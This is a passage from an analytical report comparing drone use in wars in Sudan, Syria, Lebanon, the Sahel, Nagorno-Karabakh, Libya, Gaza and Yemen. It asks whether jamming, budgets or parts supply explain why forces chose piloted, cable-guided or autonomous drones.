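The war in Sudan began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Both sides started with short-range drones, and the army armed civilian models with Ukrainian help, according to *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026). Foreign suppliers then provided much larger aircraft. The army flies Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and Akıncı drones, which crews control remotely. The RSF has Chinese-made models that Zaidan says come from the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group.

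Jamming mattered in Sudan, where the RSF used a Belarusian system, the Groza-S, to jam or deceive the army's drones. The army responded with the Safrouq, a one-way attack drone with a range of 600 kilometers, according to *Drones Take on Growing Role in Sudan’s Conflict as Technology Advances* (2025) in ADF, US Africa Command's magazine. In September 2025, military sources said the Safrouq was in action in Kordofan and Darfur (Sudan Tribune, *Sudan’s army, RSF escalate conflict with advanced drone warfare*, 2025). Neither article explains the Safrouq's "anti-jamming technology", which could be a better antenna, inertial navigation or a camera that tracks the ground.

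It is equally unclear who or what guided the RSF drones that attacked Port Sudan in May 2025. Nyala, where researchers had seen Chinese drones with a range of 250 kilometers, is about 1,500 kilometers from Port Sudan. Zaidan suggests that these drones could have reached the city, but the attacking drones must have taken off much closer or been a different type. A pilot could control a drone at such distances by satellite link, but a drone attacking an airport or a fuel depot needs only the target's coordinates, not a pilot.

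No solid public report confirms that fiber-optic drones have reached Sudan. If they haven't, that would be weak evidence of what Sudanese soldiers want, because much of the drone war there consists of long-range attacks on cities, power stations and airfields that are too far away for a cable to reach. A UN official whom Zaidan cites said drone strikes killed more than 1,100 civilians between January and June 2026, about 80 percent of the civilian deaths recorded in that period.

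### Syria in 2024 and Lebanon in 2026

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad, captured Aleppo and then Damascus in less than two weeks in late 2024. Its drone unit, the Shaheen Brigades, flew FPV drones, quadcopters that dropped munitions, and homemade fixed-wing attack drones. *The Washington Post* reported that December that Ukrainian intelligence had sent HTS about 20 drone operators and 150 FPV drones a few weeks before the offensive. The newspaper's Western sources thought this help had played only a modest part.

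The HTS campaign in Syria is a poor test of why armies choose piloted drones. Russia had electronic warfare equipment in the country, but there is little public evidence of how much jamming the rebels met on their way south, and many government units retreated with little fighting. HTS built the drones its workshops in Idlib could make, and probably could not have bought thousands of guidance modules.

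Assad's fall also cut the route through Syria that supplied Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon. When Hezbollah went to war with Israel again in March 2026, it began using fiber-optic FPV drones, and late that month it released its first video of one attacking an Israeli tank. *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) describes the drones as a way around both Israeli electronic warfare and the loss of the supply route. Hezbollah seems to make them locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics.

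A military expert close to Hezbollah put the price of the cable-guided drones at $300 to $400. That is suspiciously low, since a plain radio FPV drone cost at least $350 in Ukraine, and 10 kilometers of cable roughly doubled the price. The estimate may exclude the cable or be for a drone with a very short one.

Israel is among the world's leaders in electronic warfare, so the fighting in Lebanon shows how a weaker side adapts to it. Crissy (2026) reported in *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* that by mid-August 2026, fiber-optic FPV drones were Hezbollah's main weapon against Israeli troops, and Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures without removing the threat. The scale was small, however. Hezbollah claimed just over 70 explosive-drone attacks in the five and a half months to mid-August, or one every two or three days, whereas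 Ukrainian FPV drones engaged at least 1,000 targets a day in 2025.

### The Sahel

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, armed groups mostly attack with piloted drones, and few of the bases they attack have any working defense against them. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) covers 245 drone incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026, and reports signs that defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of them. The true number may be higher, because a video of a successful strike seldom shows whether anyone tried to jam the drone.

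The most active group is JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate. It mainly drops homemade bombs from drones that return for reuse, which conserves its scarce aircraft. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group in northern Mali, attacks less often but with better equipment, including FPV drones with anti-tank warheads.

Lyammouri and Milnes date the FLA's use of fiber-optic drones to July 2025, although elsewhere they call it only "reported". ADF's *Malian Insurgents Attack With Drones* (2026) also dates it to 2025 and identifies the FLA as the first armed group in the Sahel to use such drones. In April 2026, two FLA FPV drones reached an army position near Aguelhok despite reported jamming. They may have been controlled by cable, which radio jamming does not affect, or the jammer may have been too weak or on the wrong frequency.

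The FLA uses fiber-optic drones, which carry a heavy spool of cable, even though hardly anyone jams drones where it fights. One reason could be that the FLA also fights Russia's Africa Corps, which is more likely than a Malian outpost to have jammers. Another could be that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters with fiber-optic drones, as Goxho (2026) writes. Ukraine denied in 2024 that it had supplied drones to the rebels. Open desert also has few trees to snag the cable.

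The FLA's most ambitious attack shows why the word "swarm" can mislead. On March 11, 2026, the group sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Eighteen pilots flew them, enough for each drone to have its own pilot if the waves were about equal in size. A Russian air defense system reportedly shot down 12, and satellite pictures from the next day showed no major damage.

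Using a model based on Ukrainian training data, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack took about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones, or almost 480 hours per pilot and seven practice drones for each one launched. If these estimates are even roughly right, software that replaced the pilots would have saved the FLA a great deal of work, but the group may have had no such software. Lyammouri and Milnes think the main constraint on the region's armed groups is a lack of drones, not of skill.

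Russian forces in Mali have since copied the rebels and begun flying FPV drones, according to ADF's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026). Russia already had drones with terminal guidance and was testing autonomous ones in Ukraine. It presumably needed the more advanced drones more in Ukraine, and a plain FPV drone works well enough where jamming is weak.

Piloted drones also spread easily because a person who can fly one can teach others. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to them later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) concludes that such groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI.

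### Nagorno-Karabakh and the Kargu-2

Two wars in 2020 led many people to think that autonomous weapons were already in use. In one of them, that autumn, Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days, using Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions. Crews flew the TB2s remotely, so the debate about autonomy concerns one of the Israeli munitions, the Harop, which was designed mainly to destroy air defenses.

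The Harop descends from the Harpy, which Israel developed decades ago to find and attack radars without a pilot. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives toward the radar. Radars are unusually easy to recognize because they transmit, and few civilian objects send out a similar signal. The Harop adds a camera and a link to an operator, who can choose a target that isn't transmitting or call off the attack.

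In the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes, converted to fly without a crew, toward Armenian positions to make air defenses reveal their locations. This would have helped a human operator as much as a weapon that homes on radar, such as the Harop. No public evidence establishes that any Harop chose its own target in that war. Azerbaijan had oil money and willing suppliers, but it still relied heavily on remotely piloted drones, and it had little reason not to because Armenia's air defenses were older and its jamming was limited.

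The more famous case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, when the Turkish-backed government's forces pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News stories around the world then called this the first attack by a killer robot.

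The panel's wording supports a weaker claim. The panel also wrote that the drones "remotely engaged" the convoys, which suggests that operators were involved. The sentence about programming describes only what the weapon could do. The panel didn't identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed on its own, and it published no flight log or video of such an attack.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious reason to deny selling killer robots, and it had advertised the Kargu's autonomy and machine learning, but advertising isn't reliable evidence of an attack either. A Kargu-2 may have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody has shown that one did. The 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators recovered computers and code, is much better documented.

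Jamming doesn't obviously explain the Libyan case either. The panel credited a Turkish jamming system with neutralizing Haftar's drones, so the side with the Kargu-2 seems to have had the advantage in electronic warfare. It therefore had less need than its enemy for a weapon that works without a link to its operator.

### Israel and the United States

Rich militaries can buy almost any drone they want, so their choices show their preferences more clearly than poorer militaries' choices do. Israel has made autonomous anti-radar weapons for decades, but in Gaza after October 2023 its forces relied mainly on remotely piloted aircraft such as the Hermes 450, and on quadcopters that soldiers flew into buildings and tunnels. Hamas had little ability to jam these drones, so Israeli crews usually had a working link. Software also has difficulty recognizing targets in crowded streets and ruins.

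Israel did use software heavily at an earlier stage. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists, and said its systems only help analysts. If the report is accurate, a drone operator may have had little influence over who was on the target list.

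The United States sent remotely piloted MQ-9 Reapers, which cost about $30 million each, to search for Houthi missiles and launchers in Yemen. The Houthis shot down at least seven with missiles in March and April 2025. Replacing the pilot with software would not have made such a slow aircraft much harder to hit.

The United States copied Iran's Shahed drone to make LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000 and can fly a long route without a pilot. US Central Command said its forces first used such drones in combat in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. The command calls LUCAS autonomous, but a drone doesn't have to recognize anything to fly itself to a fixed site. An older Pentagon program, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. The shortfall reflects slow production and software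 problems as well as what commanders wanted.

### Jamming, money and parts compared

| War | Jamming the drones met | Money and parts | Main choice | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, resistance | Light, then heavy from 2024 | Poor, with parts increasingly scarce | Piloted drones, then fewer drones | Access to parts limits the choice |
| Myanmar, regime | Some by 2026 | Chinese and Russian supplies | Piloted drones, reportedly some with cable | The cable is an easy remedy when parts are available |
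| Sudan | Significant on both sides | Foreign sponsors | Large piloted drones and long-range attack drones | Too little is known about guidance |
| Syria, HTS | Unclear | Workshops and some foreign help | Piloted and homemade drones | Too short and one-sided to tell |
| Lebanon, Hezbollah | Heavy | Modest, with a broken supply line | Piloted drones with cable | Jamming leads to the cable before autonomy |
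| Sahel | Mostly weak | Poor, with few drones in stock | Piloted drones, some with cable | A pilot is good enough when the link works |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan | Limited | Oil money and foreign suppliers | Piloted drones and loitering munitions | A pilot is good enough when the link works |
| Gaza, Israel | Very light | Rich | Piloted drones | Price is not the main reason |
| Yemen and Iran, United States | Varied | Rich | Piloted drones for searching, preset routes for fixed sites | The mission decides |

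Cost alone can't explain this pattern, because Israel and the FLA have very different budgets and both chose remotely piloted drones. Jamming better explains changes within a war. Hezbollah switched to cable-controlled drones against an enemy that jams well, while much of Myanmar's resistance, which was short of parts, flew drones less. No armed group in these wars is documented to have responded to jamming by letting drones choose their own targets.

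The poorer groups' use of simple drones is weak evidence that they prefer them, because Ukrainian companies are unlikely to sell guidance modules to JNIM or Hezbollah. These groups still had some options, since detection software is free and small computers are widely sold. But they probably lacked labeled footage of their own war and engineers with months to spare, whereas the pilots they already have can fly a drone controlled through fiber-optic cable.
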